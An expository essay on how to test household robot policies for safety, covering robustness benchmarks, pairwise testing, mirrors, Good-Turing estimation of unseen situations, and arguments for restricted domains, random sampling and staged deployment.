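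Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *LIBERO-Plus*, a benchmark of 10,030 tasks, by varying task conditions in seven ways. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained version of OpenVLA, fell from 97 to 60 per cent when they moved the camera and to 37 per cent when they started the arm in a different pose, but only to 92 per cent when they changed the background. Rewording the instructions lowered it to 82 per cent, but this is weak evidence of robustness because, on one group of tasks, the policy did about as well with no instruction at all, and when asked for a different object, it usually went for the original one.

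A policy's average success rate can hide a severe drop under one particular change. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven policies under 22 kinds of change at three strengths. Success rates fell from 79–97 per cent to 40–63 per cent. One of the policies, OpenVLA-OFT, kept about two thirds of its usual success rate under most changes to the instruction, but only 0.4 per cent of it when the instruction contained distracting text.

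The timing of a change also affects how often a policy succeeds. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a policy called LingBot-VA succeeded 57 per cent of the time when the place where it had to put the object changed before the task began, and 29 per cent when that place changed during the task. Camera changes showed the opposite pattern, with 6 per cent success when the change came before the task and 61 per cent when it came during the task. A test with changes made beforehand therefore can't replace one with changes made during the task, or vice versa. The benchmark doesn't vary mass or friction.

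Scores on a fixed benchmark also tend to rise over time. The best existing policy that Fei and colleagues tested on LIBERO-Plus in 2025 scored 70 per cent, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent. Policies have probably improved, but developers may also have favoured methods that do well on the seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus. Scores are much lower on unfamiliar tasks. The best of the five policies tested in *RoboLab*, π0.5, completed 28 per cent of the 120 household-style tasks.

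### Covering every pair

Several things usually differ at once in a real home, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten factors, such as lighting and table height, with five values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At two minutes each, testing them all would take one robot 37 years of continuous operation.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. With three factors of two values each, four tests are enough instead of eight:

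| Test | Light | Table | Mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bright | Wood | Empty |
| 2 | Bright | Glass | Full |
| 3 | Dim | Wood | Full |
| 4 | Dim | Glass | Empty |

In pairwise testing, any two values of different factors, such as dim light and a full mug, appear together in at least one test. Ten factors with five values each give 1,125 such pairs. Each test covers 45 of them, so covering them all takes at least 25 tests, and in practice a few dozen. Covering every combination of values from three factors would take at least 125.

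Changes are worth testing in pairs because two together can do more harm than their separate effects suggest. Suppose a policy keeps 80 per cent of its successes in dim light and 60 per cent with a moved camera. If the effects are independent, it should keep 48 per cent under both. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times for each change and each pair of changes, and its success under pairs was consistently lower than independent effects would predict.

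*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports even larger drops, but they are harder to interpret. Two changes that π0.5 handled 70 and 93 per cent of the time reduced its success to 12.5 per cent when combined. Four very different policies fell to nearly the same level, which may mean that something was wrong with the combined scenes. In another case, adding a second disturbance raised π0.5's success from 20 to 74 per cent, so the single and combined tests were probably not equally hard.

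Because policies fail intermittently, each combination needs several rollouts. Ten rollouts of each of 40 combinations would total 400, which is feasible even on a real robot. But combinatorial testing covers only the factors that the testers thought to include.

### Mirrors

LIBERO-Plus has no mirrors, although many homes do. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added mirrors to eight tasks from the RoboDojo benchmark to create RoboDojo-Mirror. They put one or two upright mirrors beside the workspace or made the tabletop reflective. They also tested two policies on a real arm. In the table, "Astra" is an agent that uses the language model GPT-6 Astra to operate the robot.

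| Policy | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 68% | 22% | 15% | 25% |
| VPP2 | 73% | 33% | 35% | 28% |
| Awomo-0.5 | 61% | 16% | 7% | 10% |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 67% | 16% | 10% | 4% |
| Astra | 65% | 63% | 53% | 48% |
| π0.5 (real arm) | 78% | 53% | – | 28% |
| FastWAM (real arm) | 60% | 30% | – | 10% |

An upright mirror is also an obstacle, so the team repeated the simulated tests of WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 with plain panels of the same shape. WALL-OSS's success rate, calculated from the team's counts, was about 26 per cent with one plain panel, hardly better than with one mirror, so most of that drop came from the panel's presence. With two plain panels the rate was about 34 per cent, compared with 15 per cent with two mirrors, so the reflections lowered it considerably further.

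The mirrored tabletop doesn't physically obstruct the robot, but VPP2's success rate on three tasks there fell from 98 to 4 per cent. In nearly every rollout of those tasks, it closed its gripper on nothing and lifted. In other rollouts, policies seemed to reach for an object's reflection.

Astra's success rate fell the least, but it touched the mirrors in 85 per cent of the rollouts that had two. These contacts didn't count as failures, though in a home they might crack the glass. A mirror would fit in Gao and colleagues' taxonomy as a change to the scene, but a tester would still have to think of including one.

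### Estimating what nobody has seen

Good-Turing estimation gives an idea of how much a list leaves out. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing. Suppose observers record 1,000 robot jobs in people's homes and sort them into kinds of situation, and 120 kinds appear only once. The estimated share of future jobs that will be of an unseen kind is

(number of kinds seen once) / (number of observations) = 120/1,000 = 12 per cent.

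To see why, remove one job from the record and check whether the other 999 include one of the same kind. They won't if that kind appeared only once. When this is repeated for every job, 120 of the 1,000 have no match, so the next job should have about a 12% chance of being a kind not yet in the record.

Unseen situations matter for a safety claim because the robot's behaviour in them is untested. If 12% of jobs involve such situations, and the robot causes harm in a share q of those jobs, they add 0.12q to the overall harm rate. To keep that contribution below one in 10,000 jobs, q would have to be below one in 1,200, and the recorded jobs provide no direct evidence that it is.

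The estimate depends on how observers define a kind. If they write down only "moved a lamp", they count the job where the cord caught as a familiar kind. If they describe every scene in full detail, every job is unique and the estimate is 100 per cent. The estimate also assumes that future jobs come from the same mix as the recorded ones, so 1,000 jobs in flats without children would be a poor guide to homes with toddlers.

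### Restricting the robot

One position is that a robot should work only in a declared domain, as an automated car does. This is most convincing for a robot with a narrow job, such as moving dishes from a rack to a counter in a closed canteen, because testers can list the dishes, count how often each appears and keep people out of the area. For a general household robot, the developer can restrict hazards instead of tasks, for example by capping the arm's speed and forbidding knives and hot liquids. Tsai and colleagues similarly argue that safety requirements should hold in any situation, even when the robot can't complete the task.

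The main weakness of restrictions is that the robot has to recognise when one applies. Someone can hang a mirror without telling the developer, and a lamp cord can drag a pitcher off a table even when the arm moves slowly. Tsai and colleagues cite 30 trials of a four-legged robot with a safety system called CORE, in which the remaining failures came from misreading the scene or misplacing a boundary. Stopping isn't always safe, since a robot that abandons a task while holding a hot drink still has to put it down. To test for the lamp-cord problem, Tsai and colleagues suggest keeping the request and the objects' positions the same and varying only whether the cord would pull the pitcher.

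### Sampling real use

Another position is that testers don't need a complete list of possible situations if their trials are a random sample of real use. By the rule of three, if 3,000 randomly chosen jobs cause no harm, the harm rate for that mix of jobs is probably below one in 1,000, even if no two jobs were alike. This is the strongest argument for testing in ordinary homes with requests that residents choose.

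Such a sample is hard to get before deployment, because people don't yet use the robot normally. Volunteers may be tidier or more careful than later customers. Jobs in the same home also resemble each other. If the 3,000 jobs came from 30 homes, the sample could miss a dangerous feature found in up to one home in ten. An average over homes can also hide a high risk in a few of them.

### Expanding in stages

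Developers can also start with a few monitored homes and add more if little goes wrong. The evidence then comes from real use, including situations nobody would have listed. If the robot nearly hit a mirror in one of the first homes, developers could add new tests before putting it in a thousand more. They should decide beforehand which incidents would stop the expansion, since otherwise they may explain each one away.

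Suppose 100 robots, each in a different home, do 20 jobs a day for 90 days without a serious injury. That is 180,000 jobs, enough to put the injury rate below about one in 60,000. At a rate just under that limit, 1,000 robots working for the same period would do 1.8 million jobs and cause about 30 serious injuries. The trial could also have missed a hazard that exists in up to 3 per cent of homes.

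The main objection is that the people in each stage bear risks the developer hasn't yet measured. Visitors and children may not have agreed to take part. Monitoring can also miss harm that nobody reports, such as a cracked glass that breaks a week later. If the developer retrains the policy between stages, the earlier results apply to a policy no longer in use.
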